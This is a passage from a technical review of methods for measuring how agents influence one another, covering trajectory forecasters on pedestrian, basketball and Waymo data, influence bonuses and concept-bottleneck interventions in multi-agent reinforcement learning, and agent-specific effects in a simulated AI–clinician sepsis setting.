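Trajectron++ learned to use neighbours in the basketball data, where they mattered often enough, so a complete inability to learn interactions is unlikely. The researchers concluded that the standard datasets are poor tests of whether a model has learned interactions. Someone who walks straight for most of a recording and sidesteps once is easy to forecast nearly all the time, so a model can ignore other people and still have a low average error. We can therefore infer little about how pedestrians behave from the result on these datasets.

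The high scores on SportVU also need caution. As with Granger's test, a positive score suggests causal influence only if the record includes every common cause, and these recordings leave out the play the coach called. Teammates running the same play move in coordination, so one player's movements help forecast another's even when neither is reacting to the other. The control uses a random player from another game, who isn't part of that play, so it can't separate influence between teammates from the effect of a shared play.

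### Removing an input or randomising it

Makansi and colleagues themselves raise a more technical objection to measuring influence by removing an input. They cite Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), who argue in *Quantifying Causal Influences* that removal can badly underestimate the strength of a causal link.

Suppose two agents each copy the other's last move. Agent 2's next move will then repeat its own move from two steps earlier, because agent 1 copied that move and agent 2 will copy it back. A forecaster that knows agent 2's past can therefore predict the next move just as accurately with agent 1 removed, and the transfer entropy from agent 1 to agent 2 is zero. Yet forcing agent 1 to move differently would change agent 2's next move every time.

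If the copying is perfect, no amount of data can distinguish these agents from two that ignore each other and repeat their own moves from two steps earlier. Occasional mistakes make the two cases distinguishable, but removal still gives misleading answers. The formulas that Janzing and colleagues derive for this example, with two equally common moves, give the following values:

| How often each agent copies correctly | Transfer entropy | Strength when the input is randomised |
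|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.21 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 99% | 0.06 bits | 0.92 bits |

As the copying becomes more reliable, the influence gets stronger, but the transfer entropy falls towards zero.

Their alternative is to imagine cutting the link from $X$ to $Y$ and feeding the loose end with random values, drawn according to how often $X$ takes each value overall. The strength of the link is the difference this makes to the distribution of $Y$. If $Y$ also depends on $Z$, the strength is

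$$\mathfrak{C}_{X\to Y}=\sum_{x,y,z}P(x,y,z)\,\log_2\frac{P(y\mid z,x)}{\sum_{x'}P(y\mid z,x')\,P(x')}.$$

Removing $X$ from a forecast amounts to using $P(x'\mid z)$ in place of $P(x')$ in the denominator. The forecaster can then estimate $X$ from $Z$, so $X$ gets credit only for information that $Z$ doesn't provide. In the Stag Hunt study, the pruned forecast of returns was also an average over $P(x'\mid z)$, which is why a predictable teammate received so little credit.

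They illustrate the distinction with a vaccine that works less well in older people, who also ask for it more often. To measure the vaccine's strength as a cause, they would hand out the same number of doses at random. This breaks the link between wanting the vaccine and getting it, whereas a calculation that merely ignores vaccination would leave that link in place.

Randomising requires knowing how $Y$ would respond to combinations of $X$ and $Z$ that may never occur in the data, and the formula assumes that no hidden variable affects more than one of the recorded variables. When researchers randomise the input of a trained forecaster, they also rely on the forecaster's response, which may differ from the real agent's.

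Makansi and colleagues tested whether replacing neighbours instead of cutting links would change their results. Using Trajectron++Edge on the basketball data, they replaced each neighbour with a random player from another game and averaged the scores over several replacements. These scores differed only slightly from those obtained by cutting links, and the conclusions were the same. Because replacement keeps the number of players constant, this also makes it less likely that the original scores came from showing the model unfamiliar courts with players missing. They reported the check for only one model and one dataset, so randomising might still have changed the near-zero scores for pedestrians.

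### Deleting agents that a driver would ignore

The random-neighbour test relies on agents that certainly had no influence, but it doesn't identify which real neighbours did. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked people to judge which neighbours influenced a self-driving car.

They used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains recordings made by such cars. Five people examined each 20-second segment and marked every vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian whose presence would influence a human driver in any way. The researchers told them to include an agent if they were unsure, and counted an agent as *causal* if even one of the five had marked it. They accepted some false alarms so that they could be confident the remaining agents were irrelevant. Of the causal agents, 24% were marked by only one person.

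On average, 13% of the agents in a scene were causal. They were 28 metres from the car on average, compared with 49 metres for all agents. Cyclists were more likely to be causal than pedestrians or other vehicles.

The researchers then deleted agents from the input to six versions of three forecasting models, MultiPath++, SceneTransformer and Wayformer. Each model forecasts six possible paths for the car, and its error is the average distance between the true path and the closest of the six. If the labels are right, the car would have driven the same way without the non-causal agents, so deleting them should not change a good forecast.

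Deleting all of them raised the average error by only 2% to 8%, because many forecasts improved while others got worse, and these changes partly cancelled out. With MultiPath++, the error fell in 43% of scenes. Roelofs and colleagues therefore measured the size of the change in each scene, whether up or down. These changes came to 25% to 38% of the original error, and in a few scenes the error changed by several metres.

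| Agents deleted | Average change in error per scene |
|---|---|
| All causal agents | 0.145 m |
| All non-causal agents | 0.131 m |
| As many non-causal agents as there are causal ones | 0.051 m |
| All stationary agents | 0.089 m |

When the researchers deleted equal numbers of causal agents (those that matter) and non-causal agents, deleting the causal ones had almost three times the effect. The first two rows show only a slightly larger effect for causal agents because those deletions removed far more non-causal agents. The models had learned something about which agents matter, though they still relied considerably on the others.

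A model can rely on an irrelevant agent for several reasons. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that some models had memorised accidental patterns, such as the number of parked cars in a distant car park. MultiPath++ became more sensitive to the deletions when they trained it for too long, which supports this explanation. Models may also use other vehicles to infer where the road goes, even though they receive a detailed map. After the deletions, some forecast paths turned right in the middle of a straight road. Scenes with very few agents may also be so rare in training that the forecasts become unreliable whichever agents are missing.

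In the road example, a row of parked cars carries information about the road, so using it may improve a forecast in ordinary traffic. But the driver would have followed the road with or without the parked cars. An observer who deleted the row and saw the forecast change might wrongly conclude that the cars had influenced the driver.

More data and more varied training both reduced the shift. One version of MultiPath++ shifted by 37% when trained on a tenth of the data and by 25% when trained on all of it. Randomly leaving out stationary agents during training reduced the shift to 22% and made the ordinary forecasts more accurate.

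### Testing the labels in a simulator

The labels have their own weaknesses, as Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) describe in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*. Labellers were not expected to trace chains of influence. If the car was fifth in a queue, for instance, they only had to mark the vehicle directly in front, although the first vehicle could make the whole queue brake.

The labellers also judged agents one at a time, while the benchmark deletes many at once. If two pedestrians block the same path, removing only one changes nothing because the other still blocks it, so each seems irrelevant, like the duplicate neighbours that leave-one-out scores at zero. In a simulated crowd, Rahimi and colleagues found that an agent often changed its path when they removed more than two neighbours that had no effect individually. Some of the shifts on the Waymo data may therefore have been appropriate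 responses to a scene in which the car would have driven differently. The generous labelling makes this less likely, because at least one labeller would probably have marked two such pedestrians if a driver would notice them.

A simulator can replace the labels with measured effects. The researchers ran each scene twice, with and without a given neighbour, and took the average distance between the target's two paths as that neighbour's true causal effect. They then removed the same neighbour from the input of six forecasting models and compared the change in each forecast with the change in the simulation.

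The models' estimates were off by only 0.02 to 0.05 for neighbours with almost no true effect, but by 0.33 to 0.72 for neighbours that influenced the target directly and 0.35 to 0.72 for those that acted only through other agents. AutoBots, which the researchers examined more closely, mostly underestimated the effects.

Rahimi and colleagues concluded from these results that forecasters are already fairly robust to irrelevant agents. This reading is generous, because they counted a neighbour as non-causal if its true effect was below 0.02. For such neighbours, a model that ignored every neighbour would have been off by less than 0.02 and would have beaten all six forecasters. The underestimated effects are more informative.

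They also show that accurate forecasting does not guarantee accurate estimates of neighbours' influence. The model with the smallest forecasting error (0.237) had the largest errors on causal neighbours, about 0.72 for both direct and indirect influence. The model with the smallest causal errors had a forecasting error of 0.307, about 30% larger.

The researchers then trained AutoBots to rank simulated neighbours by their true effects while it also learned to forecast real pedestrians. On ETH-UCY, its forecasting error fell from 0.517 to 0.494. Adding the same simulated scenes without the ranking task reduced the error only to 0.507. The gain is small, but Makansi and colleagues had found that neighbours contributed almost nothing on this dataset. Their models may therefore have missed some usable information.

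### Newer forecasters

Most of the models discussed so far date from 2022 or earlier. Newer ones use neighbours more, and their designers present more evidence about interactions. *VISTA* (2025), for example, introduces a forecaster that provides maps of the attention between pairs of agents as a picture of social influence. On one dataset, its forecast paths had an average collision rate of 0.03%, compared with 2.14% for strong earlier models. A model could hardly avoid collisions so consistently without using information about other agents. But this doesn't show that the maps pick out the right agents, and attention weights have the problems already described for the fish network. *Learn to Quantify Social Interaction with Constraints for Pedestrian Walking* (2026) still criticises forecasters for usually pooling all kinds of social interaction together.

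The most thorough recent test is *Super Agents and Confounders* by Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026). For five traffic forecasters, they computed a Shapley value for each surrounding agent. They then compared the error with no surrounding agents, with all of them, and with only those whose Shapley values showed they had improved the forecast. BeTop forecasts two targets jointly, so for that model they kept both targets and removed all other agents.

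| Model and dataset | No surrounding agents | All agents | Only helpful agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet, nuScenes | 1.116 | 1.053 | 0.961 |
| LAformer, nuScenes | 1.024 | 0.948 | 0.882 |
| MTR, Waymo | 0.893 | 0.700 | 0.695 |
| EDA, Waymo | 0.841 | 0.673 | 0.667 |
| BeTop, Waymo | 1.221 | 0.988 | 0.912 |

Including the surrounding agents reduced the error by 6% to 7% on nuScenes, where Trajectron++ had gained nothing from them, and by 19% to 22% on Waymo. The Waymo figures may be somewhat inflated, because a road with no other traffic is unfamiliar input for these models too.

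Jost and colleagues emphasise the last column. They call agents that improve a forecast "Super Agents" and agents that make it worse "Confounding Agents", though the latter need not be a common cause of anything. They conclude that the harmful agents often cancel much of the benefit. Their figures support this for nuScenes and BeTop but hardly at all for MTR and EDA, where removing the harmful agents made almost no difference.

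The comparison is also biased in favour of the helpful agents, because the researchers picked them by checking which ones had brought the forecast closer to what happened. Even if every score were noise, keeping only the agents that happened to help would tend to reduce the error. Nobody could make this selection in advance, so the last column does not show an accuracy that a real system could reach.

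A separate test avoids this problem. Jost and colleagues trained five copies of QEANet on the same data, changing only the random seed. The sets of agents identified as helpful matched across copies about as often as they would by chance, but a single copy gave consistent results when it was run repeatedly. Anyone who analysed one trained copy would therefore find a stable and apparently meaningful set of influential neighbours, and would probably find a different set after retraining. This is a serious problem for using the scores to explain the behaviour of real drivers, which was the same for all five copies.

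The scores also matched the Waymo labels poorly. Agents that people had marked as causal improved MTR's forecasts only slightly more often than chance, and the other agents did so at chance level. The researchers conclude that the model doesn't prioritize the agents that matter.

Their deletion test suggests that this is too harsh. Deleting the causal agents shifted MTR's error by 62% per scene and EDA's by 73%, compared with 13% and 17% for the non-causal agents. For MultiPath++ in 2022, the two figures were nearly equal, at 41% and 37%. The comparison is rough because the set-ups differ, but the newer models seem to depend much more on the agents that people consider relevant. The two findings are compatible, because a model can respond strongly to the right agent but in the wrong way.

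As a remedy, the researchers added a component that compresses the information about surrounding agents, with the aim of keeping only what helps to forecast the target. It made MTR and EDA slightly more accurate and less sensitive to deletions of either kind. But when the researchers again compared separately trained copies of MTR, agreement about which agents were helpful remained low.

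## Influence between reinforcement-learning agents, measured by intervention

In a simulated game, researchers can experiment on the agents themselves. An agent's policy is a neural network, so researchers can run it on any input, including one where another agent acted differently or where the agent has a false belief about its teammate. Researchers who study recorded traffic can remove a car from a forecaster's input but not from a driver's view, so their experiments test the forecaster rather than the driver.

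### Comparing an action with its alternatives

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted agents to learn to coordinate, so they gave some of them a bonus for influencing others. For this they needed to measure influence at every step of a game. In their basic version, agent A acts first, and agent B's policy takes A's action as one of its inputs. The researchers run B's policy with the action A actually took and with the other actions A could have taken. They then compare B's response to the actual action with its average response, weighting each possible action by its probability. Added up over every agent B that A might influence, the bonus is

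$$c^A_t=\sum_{B\neq A}D_{KL}\Big[p(a^B_t\mid a^A_t,s^B_t)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{\tilde a}p(a^B_t\mid \tilde a,s^B_t)\,p(\tilde a\mid s^B_t)\Big].$$

Here $s^B_t$ is B's situation, including its memory, and $\tilde a$ runs over A's possible actions. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}[p\,\|\,q]=\sum p\log_2(p/q)$, measures in bits how far the distribution $p$ is from $q$.

Suppose A gives one of two equally likely signals. B goes left with probability 0.9 after the first and 0.1 after the second, so its average probability of going left is 0.5. If A gives the first signal, its influence is

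$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.53\text{ bits}.$$

The second signal has the same score by symmetry. The influence, averaged over A's actions in a given situation, equals the *mutual information* between A's action and B's, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

The score depends on how often A gives each signal as well as on B's responses. If B responds as before but A gives the first signal 90% of the time, B's average probability of going left is 0.82. The common signal then scores only 0.04 bits and the rare one 1.79, for an average of 0.21. If A always gives the first signal, its influence is zero, even though B would still respond to the second. A predictable agent is therefore credited with little influence, as with the pruned forecasts in the Stag Hunt study.

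Jaques and colleagues call their comparison counterfactual because it keeps B's situation fixed. However, it compares the probabilities of B's moves, not the individual moves B would make with the same random numbers. If B tosses a coin to decide whether to copy A or do the opposite, A's measured influence is zero, because B's probabilities are the same whatever A does. The influence is 1 bit if the researchers treat the result of the toss as part of B's situation.

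Unlike a score computed from trajectories, this method excludes hidden common causes. The researchers built B's policy and can record all its inputs, so they can change A's action and hold everything else constant.

### Mutual information without an intervention

The link to mutual information holds only within a fixed situation. If researchers calculate mutual information over whole trajectories, the problem of common causes returns.

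Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, studied a game in which three pursuers chase an evader, and scored the pursuers by the mutual information between one pursuer's action and another's next action. Jaques and colleagues had also used this measure. Pursuers that had learned to work together scored up to 0.375 bits, while none of the comparison strategies exceeded 0.15 bits. In one of these, a greedy strategy, each pursuer heads straight for the evader and ignores its teammates. Its score should have stayed flat, but it rose slightly when the pursuers were much slower than the evader.

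Grupen calls this "phantom coordination" and traces it to moments when the greedy pursuers happened to form a triangle around the evader, which in one episode lasted 60 steps. The pursuers' movements had a common cause, because all three were responding to the same evader. Changing a teammate's position in the input to the greedy rule would have shown that the position had no effect on the pursuer's action.

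The same problem could account for part of the 0.375 bits, but probably not most of it, because pursuers trained without being able to see each other also stayed at or below 0.15.

### Cleanup, Harvest and the agent that signalled apples

Jaques and colleagues tested the basic bonus and two variants in Cleanup and Harvest, the five-player games of cleaning and apple-picking that Kramár and colleagues also used. In the first variant, agents could also send each other symbols, and A earned the bonus for symbols that influenced B's next action. In the second, A used a learned model of B instead of B's actual policy. The scores are the total apples the group collected, minus any penalties.

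| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning agents | 89 | 485 |
| Earlier agents that dislike unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence bonus, basic version | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence bonus for symbols | 166 | 951 |
| Influence bonus from a learned model | 392 | 588 |

Each version of the bonus beat ordinary learning in both games. The researchers also emphasise that their agents beat the earlier agents, which could see each other's rewards, but the basic and symbol versions did so only in Harvest, and the learned model only in Cleanup. The results come from the best settings the researchers found for each method, with five random seeds. In Harvest they also excluded runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because having one fewer competitor raises the group's total.

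These scores show that the bonus is useful for training, but they don't directly test whether it measures influence correctly. A smaller experiment is a better check. One agent was trapped in a box, and another could either open the box or eat from an unlimited supply of apples. After training, ordinary agents never opened the box. Agents with the bonus opened it in 88% of episodes, and the influence score spiked when they did, as it should, because opening the box changes what the trapped agent can usefully do.

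In Cleanup, one agent with the bonus learned to move only when going for an apple and to stand still otherwise, while the others wandered around waiting for apples to grow. At one moment of high influence, it moved towards an apple that another agent couldn't see, which changed that agent's policy. At another, it didn't move towards the apple patch, which signalled to an agent cleaning the river that no apples had grown yet. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the dance honeybees use to signal food.

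This resembles the earlier problem of two agents and an apple, except that here the second agent couldn't see the apple, and the researchers could change the first agent's action in the second agent's input. We can therefore attribute the change in the second agent's policy to the first agent's movement, through which the apple influenced the second agent.

Two details of the setup qualify this result. The researchers gave every agent the others' actions as inputs, even when those others were out of sight, so the signal relied on information that a player looking at the board wouldn't have. And in the best settings for the basic version in Cleanup, agents received a bonus for being influenced as well as for influencing others, so they may have responded partly because responding earned them a reward.

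### When an agent's model of another is wrong

In the third version, each agent learns a model that predicts the others' next actions from its own view of the board and everyone's previous actions. To estimate its influence, A puts different actions into its model and compares the predictions, so it no longer needs access to B's policy. The model also has to predict how A's action changes the board, so A can get credit for influencing B by, for example, taking an apple that B would otherwise have collected.

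Although the model learns from ordinary trajectories, common causes of A's and B's actions are less of a problem here than usual. Everything that affects A's choice does so through what A sees and remembers, and the model receives both as inputs. Once these are fixed, the remaining variation in A's actions comes from random draws from its policy, so each step resembles a small randomised experiment on B. But this works only if A sometimes takes the alternatives. If A nearly always goes left in some situation, its model has hardly any data on what B would do if A went right, and the estimate depends on a guess.

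Jaques and colleagues say that an inaccurate model makes the influence bonus noisy. They therefore gave the bonus only when A could see B, because predictions were more accurate then, though they recognise that this may encourage agents to stay close together.

As well as being noisy, the scores are biased upward when the true influence is zero, because a Kullback-Leibler divergence can't be negative and so errors don't cancel out. Suppose B goes left half the time whatever A does, but A's model predicts 60% after one signal and 40% after the other. Both signals then score about 0.03 bits, and would score the same if the two predictions were swapped. An observer who averaged many such scores would find a small but consistent influence that didn't exist.

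Errors can also hide influence. If B's true probabilities are 90% and 10%, the same faulty model still gives 0.03 bits instead of 0.53.

Training on the bonus could worsen the errors in A's model of B, because A earns the bonus for *predicted* influence and so has an incentive to find actions whose effects the model overestimates. New data should correct the model's predictions for actions A takes often, but not for alternatives A has stopped trying. In a simulator, researchers could measure all these errors by comparing the model's predictions with B's actual policy. Jaques and colleagues instead judged the model by how many apples the agents collected, which can't establish whether its estimates of influence were right.

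### Overwriting what an agent believes

Researchers can also leave A's action unchanged and change what B believes about A. This is difficult in an ordinary policy network because nobody knows which numbers represent the other agent. Grupen solves this with a *concept bottleneck policy*, which splits the network in two. The first part estimates readable concepts from the agent's view, such as a teammate's position, the direction it is facing or whether it is carrying soup. The second part chooses an action from these estimates alone.

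Training combines the usual reward-based loss with a penalty for wrong estimates:

$$L=L_{\text{reward}}+\lambda L_{\text{concept}}.$$

The correct values come from the simulator. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or below, the agents performed about as well as ordinary ones, but when $\lambda$ was much larger, their behaviour generally broke down. To study a trained agent, Grupen overwrote an estimate, for example with zero, and measured how much reward the agents lost.

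The first test was a cooking game in which two agents put tomatoes in a pot and deliver the soup. One kitchen had ingredients and equipment on both sides, so the agents could work together or separately. In one trained pair, one agent fetched tomatoes while the other handled the dishes. Overwriting all the agents' beliefs about each other made their reward collapse. In another pair, each agent cooked on its own side, and the same change did not lower their reward. Both pairs had the same rules and kitchen, so this is convincing evidence that the method can distinguish agents that depend on each other from agents that don't. In a second kitchen, where a barrier forced the agents to pass items across, the overwriting cut rewards to near zero for all the trained pairs.

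Grupen then overwrote one concept at a time for a pair that worked together. Only overwriting the direction the teammate was facing made a difference. The agents might have failed because the false value was unlike anything they had seen, so Grupen repeated the test with all four directions, including the one the teammate faced most often. Rewards still fell. This rules out an unusual value as the sole explanation, although a common direction can still be unusual for the teammate's position.

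When Grupen trained new agents without this concept, they learned to rely on whether their teammate had soup. This suggests that several concepts carry similar information. If so, overwriting one concept at a time may miss some of the concepts that matter. Leave-one-out has the same problem with duplicate neighbours.

These results are stronger evidence than similar tests on forecasters because the altered network is the agent's own policy, so if overwriting a belief changes the network's output, it changes what the agent does. But the intervention changes the agent's belief about its teammate, not the teammate itself. To conclude that the teammate influences the agent, we also need the belief to follow what the teammate does, which the concept penalty trains it to do.

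The network might still encode extra information in the exact values of its estimates. Grupen tested for this in Clean Up (also written Cleanup) by replacing every estimate with the true value. Rewards fell only slightly, so the agents were mostly using the concepts as intended.

### Who depends on whom

Overwriting an agent's beliefs about itself can show whether that agent contributes to the team. In the cooking game, overwriting them greatly reduced the team's reward when both agents were working, but made no difference when the agent stood still for the whole episode.

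Grupen also used the method to identify roles during training in a two-against-two game of capture the flag. At one point the red team suddenly started winning. Overwriting the first red agent's beliefs about itself, its own flag or one particular opponent made it do worse, which suggested it was defending. Overwriting the second red agent's beliefs about either flag or any of the agents made it do worse, which suggested it was attacking. A recording of the game confirmed both roles.

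To find out who depended on whom in a larger group, Grupen overwrote each concept of each agent in turn in Clean Up and recorded every agent's average reward, which gave one row of numbers per intervention. Grupen then used regression to reproduce each row from a small number of the others, and drew a graph linking two interventions if one helped to reproduce the other. Two further graphs used the distances between agents and each agent's idle time instead of rewards.

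When Grupen overwrote concepts, the rewards of agents 1 and 2 changed together because the agents collided, though they first seemed to be coordinating. The reward graph had no links between their beliefs about each other. All three graphs had a strong link between two of agent 1's beliefs: where the nearest pollution was and which way agent 4 was facing. In the recordings, agent 4 kept leaving the apple patch to clean the river, and agent 1 seemed to use these two beliefs to judge when to move in and eat the apples that grew after agent 4 had left. If Grupen overwrote either belief, agent 1 lost its way and collided with agent 2.

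The finding that agent 1 exploits agent 4 is plausible, but it doesn't come from the graph alone. A link in the graph means that two interventions had similar results. It has no direction and doesn't show who benefits. Grupen inferred who exploits whom from the recordings and the rules of the game.

A toy game in the thesis shows how easily these similarities can change. Two agents each earn 1 for choosing the right lever. If both choose correctly, agent 1 can earn another 1 by choosing the right door out of two. Overwriting agent 2's belief about the levers makes it guess, so agent 1 reaches the doors only half the time and earns 1.5 on average. Overwriting agent 1's belief about the doors also leaves it with 1.5. The graph links these two interventions, and Grupen concludes that agent 1's choice of door depends on agent 2's lever. But with ten doors, agent 1 would average only 1.1 when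 it guessed the door, and still 1.5 when agent 2 guessed the lever. The results would be much less alike, even though agent 1 would need agent 2 just as much.

The reward graph is also based on very little data. Each row has only one number per agent, but the regression can use the rows of every other intervention, so many different sets of links may fit about equally well. The same link appeared in all three graphs, which gives it some support, but the graphs all describe the same interventions, and a single collision could affect rewards, distances and idle time at once.

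### Certainty and agreement

A researcher who has the agents' policies may not have their rewards. In *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025) asked whether they could tell from the policies alone which agents were helping. They reasoned that a helpful action often makes teammates more certain about what to do. For example, if agent A opens a locked door on the way to a goal, agent B will probably become more certain about which way to go.

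They call their measure an *Intended Cooperation Value*. The agents choose their moves simultaneously, so the researchers put the moves in a random order and apply them to the board one at a time. For each move, they compare the policies of the agents later in the order before and after it. If $s$ is the board before A's move and $s'$ the board after it, the change in certainty is

$$\Delta_A=\sum_{B\text{ after }A}\big[H(A^B\mid s)-H(A^B\mid s')\big],$$

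where $H(A^B\mid s)$ is the entropy of B's choice of action on that board. The final value averages this change over all time steps and all orders in which A isn't last. With three agents, that means four of the six possible orders. As with the Shapley value, exact calculation soon becomes impractical, so the researchers sample the orders at random.

$\Delta_A$ measures how B's policy would change if B could respond to the new board. It doesn't measure an effect on B's move at that step, because B has already chosen it. The word "intended" reflects the idea that A deserves credit for an opportunity even if B has already committed to something else. But the calculation doesn't take into account why A acted, so an accidental move gets the same credit as a deliberate one.

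Selmonaj and colleagues equate the change in certainty with the mutual information between A's action and B's. The two are equal only on average, and only if B's policy before the move is an average over what A might do. In some of their results, an agent's move made others less certain, which is a negative change, but mutual information can't be negative.

B's certainty can also stay the same when its preferred action changes. If B's probability of going left rises from 10% to 90%, its entropy is 0.47 bits both before and after. The researchers therefore added a measure of agreement, which compares how A and B would act in each other's situations. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetrical variant of the Kullback-Leibler divergence that ranges from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies with no overlap. A gets credit if its move makes the policies more similar. This makes sense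 if both agents should do the same thing, but two cooks may work best when one fetches tomatoes and the other carries dishes.

To check these measures, the researchers compared them with changes in the agents' *value functions*, which are learned estimates of future return. They used three games:

| Game | Change in certainty compared with change in value |
|---|---|
| Level-based Foraging: agents must surround an apple together | Both rose as agents helped each other |
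| Tag: predators chase prey | Both rose among prey, but predators made prey more certain and worse off |
| Google Research Football | Often related, but without a strict match |

In the foraging game, one agent moved to a square beside an apple. This made it clearer where the other agents should stand, and their certainty and values both rose. Over 500 episodes, the two measures generally agreed, and an agent tended to have fewer useful actions as its value rose.

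In tag, an agent's certainty about what to do is a poor sign of whether other agents are helping it. When a predator comes close, the prey becomes more certain that it should run away, but its value falls. Predators made each other less certain, which the researchers interpret as beneficial because it kept the predators' options open.

The football experiment treated the opponents as one group and the teammates as another, and measured each group's effect on the player with the ball. Just before one goal, the opponents reduced the striker's value and certainty, while the teammates made the striker more certain about shooting. Averaged over 50 matches, however, neither group had a noticeable effect on that player's value or certainty. Good and bad moments may have cancelled out, but the single goal doesn't establish a general pattern.

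Selmonaj and colleagues recognise several limits. Reconstructing the board after each separate move takes a lot of processing in complex games. The method assumes that every agent sees the whole board, and it becomes less accurate if some effects are out of view. Averaging over move orders can obscure what happened. The measure can't determine by itself whether certainty is good or bad, so users may need to know the game well enough to judge. In Tag, they must already know who is chasing whom.

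### A large effect need not help or harm

Four invented situations distinguish agent A's influence on agent B's action from the effect of that influence on B's certainty and return. In each, A chooses between two equally likely actions. The influence column uses the measure from Jaques and colleagues, and the certainty column uses the one from Selmonaj and colleagues.

| What A does | B's chance of going left: before / after / if A had done otherwise | Influence on action | Change in certainty | B's return |
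|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals an apple on the left | 50% / 90% / 10% | 0.53 bits | +0.53 bits | Rises |
| Blocks the way to an apple on the right | 50% / 90% / 10% | 0.53 bits | +0.53 bits | Falls |
| Corrects B's belief that the apple is on the right | 10% / 90% / 10% | 0.53 bits | 0 bits | Rises |
| Opens a second, equally good route | 90% / 50% / 90% | 0.13 bits | −0.53 bits | No change |

The first two rows have identical scores on both measures, although A helps B in one and harms it in the other. Neither score uses B's reward, so calculating the scores more precisely could not distinguish help from harm.

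Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may influence another without cooperating. Their games include a beam that takes 50 points from any agent it hits and 1 point from the agent that fires it. If agent B runs away from agent A's beam, A has influenced B a great deal without cooperating.

They argue that the problem doesn't arise when agents influence each other only through symbols. B learns to maximise its own reward and can ignore symbols that don't help, so it should respond only to useful ones. In support, they found that agents that were influenced more also earned more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds. This is some evidence that influence helps the agents who receive it, but the correlation could also arise because agents in runs where learning went well became better both at responding to symbols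 and at collecting apples. The argument also depends on repeated play, as the researchers note, because a speaker that misleads others will lose its influence only if they meet again.

Overwriting concepts uses rewards, but an agent's reward can fall after an overwrite even if the other agent wasn't helping it. The red attacker in capture the flag did worse with false beliefs about its opponents because it had lost accurate information about them. A group's total reward can also hide harm to individual agents. When Jaques and colleagues trained Cleanup agents partly on the rewards of the whole group, every solution that scored above 20 points left at least one agent without a positive reward.

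To find the valence of A's action, researchers have to compare B's return with what B would have received if A had acted differently. Jaques and colleagues suggest that agents could simulate how their actions affect another agent's value function, and Selmonaj and colleagues calculate such changes when they check their certainty measure. But a learned value function can be wrong, like the pruned forecasts of return in Stag Hunt. A more direct test is to restore the same moment in the simulator many times, force A to take one action in half the runs and a different one in the other half, and let each game continue to the end. The difference in B's average return is the total effect of A's action on B, including any part that passes through other agents.

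## Clinician and AI in a sepsis simulation: tracing an effect through other agents

Replaying an episode with one action changed shows the action's total effect but not how it came about. The action may have worked through the environment or through other agents' responses. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much of an effect passes through particular agents. Their main case is a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, an AI recommends a treatment, and a clinician either accepts it or overrides it with another.

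Suppose the patient dies, and a simulation shows that a different recommendation would probably have saved them. That isn't enough to blame the AI's choice, because the alternative treatment may have been no better in itself and may have helped only by prompting the clinician to step in. Jaques and colleagues measured influence only on the other agent's next move. The sepsis study traces the effect through to the patient's outcome, so it also shows whether the influence helped or harmed the patient.

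### An episode as rules and random numbers

A *structural causal model* describes an episode as a list of variables. A fixed rule computes each variable from its direct causes and a random number of its own. For several agents acting in a shared environment, the variables are the state $S_t$ and each agent's action $A_{i,t}$ at every step:

$$S_{t+1}=f\left(S_t,A_{1,t},\dots,A_{n,t},U^S_{t+1}\right),\qquad A_{i,t}=g_i\left(S_t,U^A_{i,t}\right).$$

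The state is the patient's condition, and when the clinician decides, it also includes the AI's recommendation. All chance in the episode comes from the random numbers $U$. Once $U$ is fixed, the rules determine everything that happens, so we can change one action, keep $U$ the same and recalculate the rest.

Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the random numbers are independent of each other, which rules out hidden common causes. A real clinician could break this assumption by noticing a symptom that the record omits and that also affects the patient's survival.

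### Three worlds

To measure the part of an effect that passes through the clinician, the researchers compare three versions of the episode. In the *changed world*, the AI makes the alternative recommendation and everyone responds freely. In the *original world*, it makes the original one. In the *mixed world*, the original recommendation stands, but the clinician takes the actions they took in the changed world, and the AI's later recommendations are the ones from the original world. The *agent-specific effect* for the clinician is

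$$P(\text{survival in the mixed world})-P(\text{survival in the original world}).$$

The same definition works for any chosen group of agents. Agents in the group act as they did in the changed world, and the rest act as they did in the original one.

In an invented example with one round, the AI can recommend treatment C or E. The clinician always accepts C, but accepts E half the time and otherwise gives treatment V. C saves 20% of patients, E saves 60% and V saves everyone.

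| World | AI recommends | Clinician acts as they would after | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | C | C | 20% |
| Changed | E | E | 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 100% = 80% |
| Mixed | C | E | 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 100% = 60% |

Recommending E instead of C has a total effect of $80-20=60$ percentage points, and the part that passes through the clinician is $60-20=40$ points. If E were no better than C, survival in the changed world would also be 60%, so the total effect would be 40 points, all of it through the clinician.

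If the clinician accepted every recommendation, switching from C to E would raise survival from 20% to 60%. This effect of E on the patient alone is 40 points, more than the other 20 points of the total. The two parts add up to 80 points, more than the total of 60. They overlap because a better recommendation makes no difference to the half of the patients who get V anyway.

### Why two worlds are not enough

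The standard tool for tracing an effect along chosen routes is the *path-specific effect*, which compares only two worlds. It gives the same answer in the one-round example. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that this older measure can give the wrong answer with more rounds, where the AI and the clinician respond to each other's actions.

A clinician may ignore the AI and take over whenever the patient is in critical condition. A different first treatment might keep the patient from becoming critical, so the clinician would not take over. One version of the path-specific effect is always zero for this clinician because it blocks the route from the treatment through the patient's condition to the clinician. If we reopen that route, the measure also includes the treatment's direct benefit, so a clinician who never overrides the AI can get a positive score.

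The mixed world avoids both errors. The clinician's actions come from a world where everyone responded freely, but the patient still receives the original first treatment unless the clinician overrides it.

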